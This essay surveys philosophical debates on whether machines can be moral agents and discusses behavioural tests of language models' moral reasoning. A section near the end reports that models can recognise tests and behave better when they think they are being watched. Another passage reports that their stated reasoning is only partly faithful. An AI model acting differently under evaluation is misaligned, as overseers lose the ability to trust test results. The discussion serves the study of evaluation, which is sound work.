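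Suppose that 95 out of 100 soldiers are fighting to protect their neighbours and 5 out of hatred, and that 100 machines would attack the same targets. If only bad reasons matter, the machines are better because they fight without hatred. But if good reasons also matter, we would lose something by replacing the other 95 soldiers. The example of the racist soldier shows at most that bad reasons matter, so Purves and colleagues need the example of the sociopathic soldier to show that it is also bad to have no moral reasons at all.

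That case is less convincing if we remember how hard such a man is to trust. He obeys the rules now, but we may doubt that he would if his officers weren't watching, and we may not want him back in town with military training. If we could be sure that he would never break a rule, some of the objection to sending him would disappear. Anyone who still objected would probably be objecting to his indifference itself, as Purves and colleagues intend, but others might have no objection left.

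In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), Simpson rejects the argument more directly, saying there is very good reason to think it unsound. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Michael Robillard argues that both arguments rely on the incoherent idea of a weapon that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them.

It doesn't seem incoherent to say that something can make decisions without being morally responsible for them. A dog does this when it decides which way to run. But the dog also has a reason for running, such as chasing a ball. If a weapon makes decisions even in the way a dog does, it is odd to say that it acts for no reasons. Purves and colleagues would do better to say only that it can't act for *moral* reasons, as they do of the sociopath.

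### Moral agency or the ethics of deployment?

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom had earlier proposed the right-reasons objection, concede that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. They offer a different objection, based on what soldiers owe each other.

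On Skerker and colleagues' account, soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked by the other side, but only to enemies who can have duties towards them. An officer can't pass this permission to attack on to a machine, just as an accountant whose client lets him see her tax records can't send them to another firm. A machine might obey the rules of war perfectly, but they think it couldn't distinguish moral rules from rules for matching shirts and ties. They also think it couldn't appreciate what it takes from the people it kills, because it has no life of its own to value, whereas even a sociopath values his own life.

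This objection does depend on whether the weapon is a moral agent. It also no longer applies to the racist soldier, who can have duties to people he hates. But soldiers never sign such an agreement, so we have to ask what they would reasonably accept. A soldier who expected to surrender one day might prefer to face a machine that always recognized a white flag.

The original right-reasons argument is mainly about deployment. On that argument, sending the racist soldier is wrong for much the same reason as sending the weapon, even though he is a moral agent. Madock's main example also supports focusing on deployment. He imagines countries settling their disputes with battles between machines in an unpopulated area, and argues that the right-reasons argument absurdly implies that even this is wrong. It probably doesn't, because premise 1 is about decisions to kill people, and these machines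 make none. But they are as unable to act for moral reasons as any other weapon, so that inability can't be enough to make using them wrong.

Only premise 2 concerns moral agency, and a person can accept it without objecting to the weapons. A guide dog isn't a moral agent either, but its owner trusts it with her life when it refuses to step in front of a car.

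## Can the extra capacities be stated as observable dispositions?

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. The owner of a guide dog relies on its disposition to respond to cars, even on days when no car comes. If the capacities that moral agency requires are also dispositions, we could find out who has them by seeing how people, animals and machines respond when circumstances change.

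The efficient planner shows why it is promising to state the extra capacities as dispositions. In the city where the police always detain drivers after an accident, she takes the same routes as a considerate courier, but only she would change them if the detentions stopped. Her lack of the extra capacities therefore shows in her dispositions, though not in her driving record.

### Behdadi and Munthe's argument

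Behdadi and Munthe begin with practical rationality, which involves forming goals, holding beliefs, weighing them and acting on the result. They say these capacities are all dispositional and so seem to require only the right pattern of responses. For instance, a woman's belief that the milk is off is roughly her disposition to pour it away, warn her son about it and be surprised if it tastes fine. On this view, a stock-trading program or the Go-playing program AlphaGo can be practically rational within its narrow field.

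Behdadi and Munthe then extend the argument to moral competence. Even if this involves substantial cognitive abilities, these too can be understood as dispositions, and a machine might have them. They mention Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's proposal for a machine that starts with some built-in principles and learns the rest from people's moral judgments, much as a child does. Hubert Dreyfus thought that human reasoning depends more on intuition than on conscious thought, but Behdadi and Munthe reply that a machine might emulate intuition as well.

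Finally, they consider the claim by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser that no artificial intelligence could ever have practical wisdom. They say that without independent support, this claim seems to assume what it is supposed to prove.

That criticism is fair, especially as the codifiability argument, which might have provided the support, seems to rely on two meanings of "rule". But it would also beg the question to assume that practical wisdom is *only* a set of dispositions. We could describe pain as a disposition to wince, complain and take aspirin, but most people would think the description left out the important part, how pain feels. Behdadi and Munthe show that moral competence might consist of dispositions, which is enough to answer someone who rules out machines in advance, but they don't show that it does.

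Behdadi and Munthe find it harder to dismiss the objection that dispositions are insufficient because moral competence requires phenomenal consciousness. But they ask why we should deny that a machine is conscious if it behaves enough like a human being.

### Evidence, identity and getting it right

People who connect moral agency with dispositions may hold either of two very different views. They may think the dispositions are evidence of moral agency, in the way that a rash is evidence of measles even though a person can have either one without the other. Or they may think moral agency just is a set of dispositions, in the way that the solubility of sugar is its tendency to dissolve.

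Johansson (2010), in *The Functional Morality of Robots*, can be read as treating the extra capacities as observable dispositions. She says we judge whether a human is a moral agent by how they behave and the reasons they give, and that we should use the same criteria for robots. One of her arguments is that we can't tell who really understands a moral situation and who is only using the words correctly. She also asks us to consider a human mind transferred into a computer, and aliens who are actually robots. If your neighbour of ten years turned out to be such an alien, it would be odd to decide that she had never been to blame for anything.

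Behdadi and Munthe call this an "as if" approach, on which we should treat a being as if it has beliefs, desires or consciousness when it shows the features we usually take as signs of them. They note that Johansson's view could mean that consciousness is separate from its signs or that it is nothing more than those signs. They prefer the more cautious reading that she leaves this open and says only what we should do in practice.

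Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson ask for less. In a passage that Behdadi and Munthe quote, they say that doing the right thing in a dilemma requires neither free will nor intentionality. A machine needs only to act as morality requires and to justify its action by citing an acceptable principle "that it is following". Their program, for example, advises health workers whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. It learned from a handful of cases that a worker should try again to persuade the patient if the decision isn't fully autonomous and the refusal would cause harm or the loss of a great benefit.

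The words "that it is following" mean that the Andersons' requirement can't be only about what an agent does and says on one occasion. After her course on morality, the planner could take the long route because of the police and tell everyone that it is wrong to injure people to save time. She would be doing the right thing and citing a good principle, but she wouldn't be following it. To find out whether she was, we would have to ask what she would do if the police weren't there. The Andersons' program follows its principle, since it uses the principle to reach its advice, but it can't recognize a broken promise or a theft. It can therefore get a moral question right without having most of what Himma calls moral knowledge.

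### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by seeing whether someone who exchanges written messages with it can tell it from a person. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser described a version in which the conversation is about morality. The machine passes if the judges can't tell its answers from a person's.

One problem is that a judge could identify the machine because it answers better than a person would. Allen and his colleagues therefore considered a comparative version, in which a judge reads pairs of descriptions of what a person and a machine did in morally significant situations, and says which of the two acted less morally. The machine passes if the judge doesn't choose it significantly more often than the person. It doesn't have to explain its actions. They pointed out that a machine that passes might still behave worse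 than we would want, because people often behave badly.

The comparative test may be useful to someone buying a robot, but it is a poor test of moral agency because it measures how *good* an agent is. Philippa Foot's villain is a moral agent, but he would do worse on this test than almost anybody. He might even do worse than a cash machine that never cheats its customers, though the machine isn't a moral agent.

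The original version has the opposite problem, since the planner might pass it after her course. People can talk well about honesty and still keep the extra change when a shop assistant makes a mistake. Johansson thinks we should hold a robot morally responsible if it passes a moral Turing test, and Bohn, in *The Moral Turing Test*, argues that passing is enough to show that something acts morally. *When is any agent a moral agent?* rejects the test as a litmus test and sets out conceptual preconditions for moral agency. Whether passing is good evidence seems to depend on the questions. A judge who keeps changing the facts of a case can find out which facts affect the candidate's answers, while one who asks only about famous dilemmas learns what the candidate has heard about them.

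### Why "would do X if Y" can mislead

Whether something would break when struck doesn't settle whether it is fragile. A glass packed in foam wouldn't break, but it is still fragile, because the foam only *masks* the disposition. Steel isn't fragile, but a steel mug would break when struck if it had a tiny explosive charge that went off at a tap. The charge would make the mug *mimic* a fragile object.

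Moral dispositions can be masked too. A bank clerk who hands over her customers' savings because a robber is threatening her son is still honest. A nurse at the end of a double shift may not notice that a patient is frightened, though she would have noticed at once that morning.

The threat of detention makes the planner mimic a considerate person in the same way. The man who returns a lost wallet because his neighbours are watching also mimics an honest person.

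We can often deal with such cases by changing the conditions. We can unpack the glass, let the nurse sleep, or see what the man does with a wallet on an empty street. But we have to know what to change, and nobody could list in advance everything that might mask or mimic kindness. Adding "in normal conditions" doesn't help much, because in the planner's city it is normal for the police to detain drivers.

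So no finite checklist of the form "would do X if Y" is likely to define moral competence. Moral competence may still be a disposition, because fragility has the same problem and is a disposition if anything is. But someone might pass every item on a checklist without being morally competent, or fail an item despite being so.

### Block's machine

Novelli's *Psychopathic Killer Robots!* describes a program Ned Block imagined that perfectly mimics how his Aunt Bertha talks. The program contains an enormous table of things people might say to her, each with the reply she would give. When someone types a sentence, the program looks up the reply.

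Suppose the table also covers every conversation about right and wrong that anyone could have with Aunt Bertha. The program would then handle altered cases as well as familiar ones, because the table would contain replies to both. It would have all of her dispositions to answer moral questions. But it would never work out an answer itself, and any good sense in its replies would be hers.

Novelli, discussing which machines have moral standing, thinks we can ignore Block's table in practice. Stuart Shieber calculated that even a table using all the storage in the universe could cover only about 37 seconds of conversation. So if something talks sensibly about morality for an hour, it isn't looking up every reply in such a table.

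This is a good reason to keep treating conversation as evidence, but not to accept that moral competence is simply a disposition to give the right answers. On that view, Block's machine would be morally competent even if it were too large to build.

### What happens inside

When Aunt Bertha hears that Ben left Rosa without a lift to the hospital, she forms a belief about him. That belief affects what she says about Ben, whether she asks him to collect her own prescription, and how surprised she is when he apologizes. In Block's machine, no single state has all these effects, because every possible conversation has its own entry in the table.

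We can still call Bertha's belief a disposition if we include its tendency to cause other states of mind as well as behaviour. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind usually think of beliefs this way. They hold that a state is a belief because of what causes it and what it causes, inside the person as well as outside.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, points out that "functionalism" names two different views of moral agency. One requires only that a moral agent meet certain functional or behavioural conditions, while the other also requires beliefs, desires and other intentional states, which it takes to be functional states. Gudmunsen prefers the second view, arguing that if an agent's internal states are more than the functional states we ascribe from outside, a moral agent plausibly needs the internal ones too.

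Looking inside an agent also raises the question of which internal facts matter. Semler's *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) begins with TJ, an extraterrestrial who speaks English and gets on with people. She asks whether our opinion of TJ should change if we learned that TJ's brain was made of gummy worms, or that a crowd of shrunken humans was operating TJ from a control room inside. The gummy worms seem not to matter if they are organized so that TJ's beliefs and aims work together as ours do. The humans might matter a good deal, because they may be the ones who decide what TJ does and deserve the blame for it. If we found Block's table inside TJ, we should conclude that TJ had never thought about anything we said.

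The view that moral competence consists of dispositions is therefore much more plausible if those dispositions include how an agent's internal states affect one another. But these dispositions are harder to observe. A teacher who suspects a pupil of copying can set a new problem or ask to see the working. Similarly, we mostly have to test people by seeing how they respond to new situations, though with a machine we may also be able to inspect the internal states.

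### Ten right answers

A calculation with invented figures shows how much new problems can help to distinguish a competent moral agent from a mimic. Suppose the competent agent answers 95% of moral questions correctly, whatever their wording. A mimic that has learned the standard answers to well-known cases is also right 95% of the time when the wording is familiar, but only 60% of the time on altered cases. For example, it may know what people usually say about a runaway trolley heading for five workers, and say the same when the five are shop dummies.

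Ten right answers to familiar questions tell us nothing about which of the two we are talking to, because both were equally likely to give them. Altered questions are much more informative:

- The competent agent has a 0.95¹⁰ chance of getting all ten right, or about 60%.
- The mimic has a 0.60¹⁰ chance, or about 0.6%.
- Ten right answers therefore favour competence by (0.95 ÷ 0.60)¹⁰, or about 99 to 1.

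If we began by thinking that the two were equally likely, ten right answers should make us about 99% sure that we are talking to the competent agent. If only one candidate in a hundred is competent, the same ten answers bring us only to an even chance. One mistake doesn't rule out competence. The mimic gets 40% of altered questions wrong and the competent agent gets 5% wrong, so a wrong answer favours the mimic by 8 to 1, but nine right answers and one wrong one would still favour competence by nearly 8 to 1.

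The calculation assumes that each answer is a separate piece of evidence, but ten versions of the trolley story with different shop dummies would be closer to one question than to ten. It also assumes that the mimic hasn't seen the altered cases before, which won't be true for long once people start publishing them.

Suppose one agent has feelings and another has none, but their dispositions are exactly the same. Both are equally likely to give any particular answer, so no number of questions can change the odds that the agent being questioned is the one with feelings. More questions can expose a mimic that has learned only the usual answers, because its answers to unusual questions may differ from those of an agent with feelings.

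### If no test can detect feeling

Some philosophers argue that moral agency can't require consciousness, because we are good at telling who is a moral agent but don't know who is conscious. Gudmunsen calls this argument the epistemic challenge and considers two replies to it. One is that we do know other humans are conscious, and the other is that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. To meet these replies, Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness we know much less about.

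That answers the first reply better than the second, which fits Torrance's realism about consciousness. We have little practice deciding which non-humans are moral agents, so we may be as unsure about that as about which are conscious.

Novelli is more hopeful about the evidence, arguing that if people who lack certain feelings do badly at a task, and a machine reliably does it well, this is some evidence that the machine has those feelings. Novelli's example is psychopaths, who often use moral words in ways that don't make sense. But a machine might do the task without those feelings, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Researchers also now disagree about how much feeling psychopaths lack.

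### From moral patients to moral agents

Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, argues that behaviour is enough to justify treating a being as having moral status, a view he calls ethical behaviourism. On this view, if we shouldn't hurt a dog because it can feel pain, and a robot consistently behaves as the dog does when in pain, we shouldn't hurt the robot either.

Danaher thinks that we can find out about sentience only through behaviour, though he allows that moral status may depend on sentience itself and doesn't say that pain is a kind of behaviour. Behaviour here includes brain activity, which scientists learn to interpret partly by asking people in scanners what they feel. We also rely on behaviour to catch people who are pretending. If a friend limps into your office and the next day you see him jumping up and down a hundred times, his later behaviour gives you good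 reason to think he was faking.

His argument is about moral patients, since it concerns what people owe to robots, but one of his principles mentions duties as well as rights. Under this principle, if two beings behave in roughly the same way, and we ascribe rights and duties to one because of that behaviour, we must ascribe the same rights and duties to the other or reconsider our reasons. Someone could apply this to moral agents, but they would have to look for different behaviour. We can observe a yelp in a second, but it may take a year to see whether someone keeps a promise after it has become inconvenient. We would also want to know whether they change their plans when the harm would be worse, make amends when nobody is watching, and reject blame that they don't deserve. *Nonhuman Moral Agency* suggests thinking of moral agency as the competence to participate in moral practices, and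 participants do these kinds of things.

They would also have to explain why something's origins don't weaken the evidence. Danaher says that if you learned that your spouse of twenty years was a silicon-based alien, it would be cruel to stop treating them as someone who matters. That seems right, but how a thing came to behave as it does can still affect what its behaviour shows. A parrot that says "sorry" has probably just heard the word a lot. Smids (2020) critically assesses Danaher's theory and discusses it in connection with inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whatever best explains what we observe. If engineers have built a robot to apologize convincingly, their work may explain its apologies better than remorse does. Danaher can reply that we should keep testing the robot, and one that apologized only when it was at fault would be harder to explain in this way.

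Treating something as a moral agent when it isn't one and excluding a real one also do different harms, and caution doesn't clearly favour risking either mistake. Behdadi and Munthe think we should take a precautionary approach, and would rather treat some things as moral agents when they aren't than exclude real ones. The same policy is attractive for moral patients, because if we are wrong we have usually only been kinder than necessary. But if we wrongly treat something as a moral agent, we may blame a thing that can't deserve it, and Véliz worries that its makers would then escape blame. If we exclude a real moral agent, we would be managing someone we ought to be reasoning with.

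How much we can learn from dispositions therefore depends on the capacity we are looking for. The table includes both outward behaviour and the internal dispositions that Block's machine lacks.

| Proposed requirement | Dispositions to look for | How much they capture |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge (Himma) | Applies moral rules correctly in clear cases, including new ones, and uses them in deciding what to do | Nearly all of it, unless having moral concepts requires consciousness, as Himma thinks |
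| Moral understanding (Hills, Sliwa) | Gets from reasons to verdicts and back in altered cases, and notices reasons that nobody has pointed out | Nearly all of it, since Hills and Sliwa already describe it as abilities |
| Moral sensibilities (Macnamara) | Accepts deserved blame, rejects undeserved blame, and makes amends because it has wronged someone | Most of it if sincerely acknowledging a fault is enough, but not the feeling of guilt |
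| Empathic rationality (Torrance) | Gives weight to other beings' experiences for their own sake, even when they are unlike its own | The weight it gives them, but not the felt identification that Torrance thinks essential |
| Ethical reasoning (Asaro) | Asks whether it ought to do something as well as whether it would work, and decides differently depending on the answer | Most of it, though we may need to look inside to tell reasoning from an excuse made up afterwards |
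| Moral judgment (Purves and colleagues) | Sees what to do in unforeseen situations that no rule settles | The skill itself, but not consciousness, if acting for the right reasons requires it |

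## What behavioural tests of language models show

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They will produce a verdict on almost any moral case, with an explanation, so researchers can test for several of the dispositions in the table above by changing the details of a case and asking again.

### GPT-4 against the undergraduates

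An early study, *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), used ten descriptions of bad behaviour, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Students on a philosophy course explained why each act was or wasn't wrong, and the researchers paired the best student answer for each act with GPT-4's first answer. 286 American adults compared the answers without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

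Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, fair and trustworthy, and thought their author was more virtuous. The preference was reliable but modest, with a median of 1.4 points in GPT-4's favour on a scale from −10 to 10. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of the participants identified it more than half the time. Many said they recognised it by its word choice or length, so GPT-4 could fail this part of the test without reasoning any worse than the students.

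The study is relevant to moral understanding because explaining a verdict is one of Hills's six abilities. But people have often explained what is wrong with armed robbery, and the participants couldn't ask follow-up questions, so GPT-4 might only have been repeating common explanations.

### Performance and competence

To address this problem, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind, the philosopher Joshua May and their colleagues distinguished moral *performance* from moral *competence* in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. Performance is giving morally appropriate answers, and competence is giving them on the basis of what matters morally, according to the university news site UAB Reporter (2026). Competence is therefore close to responsiveness to moral reasons. It doesn't require guilt, which Macnamara's account requires, or reliably acting well, which Sliwa's account requires.

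To test for competence, Haas and colleagues recommend asking models questions they can't have seen before, including one about artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also recommend changing the facts of a case. A competent model should change its verdict when the new facts matter morally and keep it when they don't. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong, but it may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

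May doesn't think current models are morally competent, though he says future ones might be. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also denies that current models are competent in a strong sense that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. But good answers alone could never establish competence in this sense, because it includes so much that philosophers disagree about.

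### Noticing what matters

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can ignore morally irrelevant facts like the day of the week. They gave eight models 1,000 short cases and asked them to list the morally relevant features of each. Then they repeated the cases with distractions, such as an emotional anecdote, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation, and used software to score how similar in meaning the new lists were to the old ones.

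The models' average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists about unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were. A much smaller model sometimes scored no better than 0.61, which suggests the method can detect failures.

These results bear on Himma's requirement that a moral agent spot the facts that make a rule relevant. But as Kilov and colleagues point out, a model could score highly by repeating the same vague list, so a stable list isn't necessarily a good one. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) provides some evidence about the quality of models' lists. When leading models wrote marking guides for moral analyses, they included 83–89% of the considerations in guides written by people.

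Current models seem good at identifying morally relevant facts when asked to. Noticing such facts without being asked is harder, as it was for the lecturer who kept asking the same woman to take the minutes.

### The same quarrel told differently

Models' verdicts are less stable than their lists of relevant facts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 stories from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault in these stories. The researchers then altered the stories or the instructions while trying to keep the quarrel the same.

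| What changed | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the model answered three times) | 8.3% of cases had at least one different answer |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions went in a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| The model received only the story, with no instructions | 55.0% |

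The last figure is the least certain, because another model had to infer a verdict from free-form advice, and two people who classified a sample of this advice agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time. But there seems to be no good reason for the position of the instructions to affect who was at fault. Oh and Demberg (2025) similarly found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that answers could depend on whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Even models designed to reason before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study.

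Most of the instability was in close cases. In one story, a man tried to nudge his anxious girlfriend away from caffeinated tea, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him, although the remark might be evidence of his attitude but doesn't change what he did.

Himma requires correct answers only in clear cases, so inconsistent verdicts about the tea don't show that a model lacks moral knowledge. They are stronger evidence that it lacks the moral judgment that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser describe, which is most useful in unclear cases. But people's moral judgments also shift with wording, and the study didn't test how often people would change their minds about the same stories.

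### Ranking wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models weigh moral considerations consistently. They showed five models pairs of wrongs drawn from seven kinds, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and asked which was worse. If a model treats hitting someone as worse than cheating him, and cheating him as worse than betraying him, it should also treat hitting him as worse than betraying him. If it doesn't, no ranking of the three wrongs can explain its choices.

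Each of the five models made 12 sets of 21 comparisons, 60 sets in all. The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 sets. In just 8 sets, the model favoured the higher-ranked wrong in every pair with a probability of at least 90%. GPT-5.2 did best, with choices that fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

The models also received every pair in both orders. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form a ranking. Some of these changes may be minor, since two wrongs can be almost equally bad and swapping a single pair produces a new ranking. But in one set, physical harm moved from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

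Averaging the answers hid this. Four of the five models then seemed to have nearly the same ranking as each other, and one similar to most people's, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. A researcher who looked only at the averages would have concluded that the models had stable values, which their individual choices didn't show.

The difference in rankings between sets doesn't matter much, because a particularist such as Dancy wouldn't expect a good judge to rank loyalty and fairness the same way in every situation. But a wrong isn't worse under any moral theory because it is listed first, so the study is some evidence against good moral judgment in these models. An important limitation is that the models had to answer at once, without reasoning first.

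### Right once and right every time

Language models are also inconsistent on questions that aren't about morality. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 such questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar versions, to check whether a model that answered one version correctly would also answer the others correctly.

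The best five models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but the chance that they would answer all four versions correctly four times in a row averaged only 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 91% to 63%. Some drop is inevitable when a model has sixteen chances to make a mistake, and occasional mistakes don't show that it lacks an ability. People can count mugs, but they got only 91% of the original questions right.

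In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or overlooked a detail that the researchers had changed in a well-known puzzle. These mistakes are more revealing than the others because a mimic that had memorised the usual answers would make them too. Moral tests also need to repeat each altered case, because one right answer is weak evidence of how a model tends to answer.

### Do the stated reasons produce the answer?

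A model that always gave the right verdict might still not reach it for the reasons it states. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (*Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, 2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas. They classified the justifications using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the responses were at the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults.

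Kasat and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to sound like mature moral thinkers. The models' appeals to universal principles in all six dilemmas don't establish this, since a moral philosopher might make the same appeals. Stronger evidence is that some models gave a high-minded justification for a choice that fitted a lower stage, although in most models the justification and the choice broadly agreed.

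Agreement doesn't show that the justification produced the choice. *MoReBench* (2025) describes a more direct test, which replaces a model's reasoning with an expert's reasoning for either the same choice or the opposite one. This could change the model's choice, which it shouldn't if the reasoning were only for show. *MoReBench* concludes that the models' written reasoning is "moderately faithful".

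This is relevant to whether models act for moral reasons, as Purves and colleagues require, and whether they reason ethically, as Asaro requires. But a model that accepts any argument it is given would be like Sara, who does whatever her adviser calls right. To rule this out, researchers could give the model both good and bad arguments and see whether it rejects the bad ones.

A mismatch between judgment and choice can also have an innocent explanation. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models judged patients' responsibility for unhealthy behaviour much as people did, but didn't act on that judgment when allocating care. This resembles the efficient planner, who knows about wrongs without using what she knows, but it also resembles the many doctors who think a smoker is responsible for smoking and treat him like anyone else because they believe blame shouldn't affect treatment.

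### When a model recognizes a test

All these studies assume that a model behaves much the same way outside the test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) explains that this assumption is weaker if the model can tell tests from ordinary use and acts differently in each. There is evidence of both. Leading models have distinguished records of tests from records of ordinary use better than chance, though less well than people. In tests for secret misbehaviour, models sometimes behaved better when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and removing this reasoning could make them behave worse.

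A model that recognizes a test may behave well only because it is being tested, like a man who returns a wallet because his neighbours are watching. Suppose a model lies in half of its conversations but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes nine tests in ten. It would lie in only about 5 of 100 tests, and we would greatly overestimate its honesty.

A model that recognizes a test can hide a lack of motivation more easily than a lack of ability. A pupil who never learned long division still can't do it when she knows she is sitting an exam, but a prisoner hoping for release can easily pretend to be sorry. Test recognition is therefore less of a problem for tests of moral knowledge and understanding than for tests of whether a model would keep a promise or make amends.

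Researchers can't rely on a model to say when it has noticed that it is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes instructions for scoring this awareness, which warn that a model may suspect a test without saying so. It is better to make tests hard to tell from ordinary use, just as a shop owner learns more about the staff from an inspector they take for a customer.

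### What the tests leave out

The tests provide little evidence about moral sensibilities, because nobody blamed the models for anything they had done. Researchers could accuse a model of one mistake it had made and another it hadn't, then check whether it accepted only the first accusation and tried to put things right.

None of these studies bears on felt empathy, which Torrance and Véliz consider essential. Aharoni and colleagues asked participants which answers were more compassionate and found no clear preference between GPT-4's and the students'. But participants were judging how compassionate the words seemed, and people can write compassionate words without feeling compassion.

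## Degrees of moral agency and the beings a requirement leaves out

GPT-4 can explain what is wrong with armed robbery, but it may feel nothing for the victim. A two-year-old who brings her blanket to a crying friend feels for him but couldn't explain why comforting people is good. Each has some of what philosophers think a moral agent needs, so perhaps moral agency comes in degrees.

### Asaro's scale

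Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, suggests treating moral agency as a continuum. He compares robots with children, who can't sign contracts or buy tobacco and whom we don't hold fully responsible for what they do. He describes four stages, which a hospital robot that hands out scarce medicine can illustrate:

1. *Moral significance.* The robot makes decisions that matter morally, even if it makes them by rolling dice or serving whoever comes first.
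2. *Moral intelligence.* People build an ethical system into the robot, so that it compares how badly each patient needs the medicine.
3. *Dynamic moral intelligence.* The robot learns new ethical lessons. It might start to consider something its designers overlooked, such as whether a patient has children to look after.
4. *Full moral agency.* The robot is responsible for what it does and has rights to life and liberty.

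Behdadi and Munthe list Asaro among those who think that moral agency requires the ability to reason ethically, but his article is less definite. Ethical reasoning first appears at the second of his stages of moral agency, well short of full agency. He says only that the last stage "might require any number of further elements", such as consciousness, the ability to feel pain or fear death, and reflection on one's own ethical system. He also says that we call a system amoral if it makes no choice or uses no ethical system in choosing, which comes close to making ethical reasoning necessary. But he doesn't argue for this, because his main aim is to keep robots from doing harm and people from escaping responsibility for it. He thinks the law can help with both before anyone settles what moral agency "really is". So anyone who wants to require ethical reasoning needs an argument from elsewhere,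 such as Sparks's point that a moral agent must be able to ask whether it would be right to act on a motive.

A single scale also assumes that the capacities arrive in a fixed order. A four-year-old already feels pain, one of Asaro's examples for the final stage, but is still poor at the reasoning that belongs to the second. A machine might acquire the two in the opposite order. Legal ages can mislead too, since a 17-year-old who is too young to buy cigarettes may deserve full blame for stealing them. In *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, Simoneau-Gilbert (2025) argues that moral agency does not begin at a threshold, and distinguishes capacities to know what matters morally from capacities for self-control. A child may have developed one kind much further than the other, so moral agency seems better understood as several capacities that each come in degrees.

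### Moor's four kinds

James Moor's classification is more widely used. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes:

- *ethical impact agents*, whose actions have good or bad effects, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time
- *implicit ethical agents*, which have safeguards built into their design, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount
- *explicit ethical agents*, which identify what matters ethically in a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict
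- *full ethical agents*, which can do this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adults do.

The first kind matches Asaro's moral significance, and the third roughly matches his moral intelligence. Moor has no separate stage for learning, because he sees training a neural network as one way to build an explicit ethical agent. For Moor, even a watch can be an agent of a sort, so he uses "agent" much more loosely than Formosa and colleagues, who don't think current AI has genuine agency.

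Moor thinks a robot could make good ethical decisions without consciousness, just as a computer plays good chess without it. The robot could also infer what people need instead of relying on empathy. But an act's moral worth, unlike the quality of a chess move, seems to depend on why the agent did it. Véliz claims that explicit and full ethical agents are the same, because only a sentient being could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. Language models can already identify many ethical problems when asked, so this claim is plausible only if responding adequately means more than giving a good answer.

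Moor's explicit agents are not clearly moral agents in the sense that they can appropriately be blamed. He says that if one made a bad decision, we could repair or reprogram it.

### Children, elephants and companies

The table applies the proposed requirements to three kinds of being whose moral agency is in doubt. Many of the entries are debatable.

| Requirement | Four-year-old | Elephant | Company |
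|---|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | Meets it in simple matters | Fails, for lack of moral concepts | Meets it, if its judgments are its own |
| Moral understanding | Has some | Fails | Meets it, on the same condition |
| Moral sensibilities | Has some | Probably fails | Fails if guilt is necessary, but may pass if admitting fault is enough |
| Empathic rationality | Has some | May have some | Fails |
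| Ethical reasoning | Has a little | Fails | Meets it, if its reasoning is its own |
| Moral judgment | Has some in familiar situations | Probably fails | Depends on its members |

The elephant tends to do better on requirements that emphasize feeling, and the company on those that emphasize knowledge or reasoning. The child meets all of them to some extent, which may be why people find it natural to treat her as a developing moral agent.

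### Can animals act for moral reasons?

Researchers saw an elephant called Grace trying to help the dying matriarch of another family. A dog in Chile dodged traffic on a busy road to drag an unconscious dog to safety. Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, argues that some animals, though not moral agents, are *moral subjects*, meaning that moral considerations at least sometimes motivate them to act.

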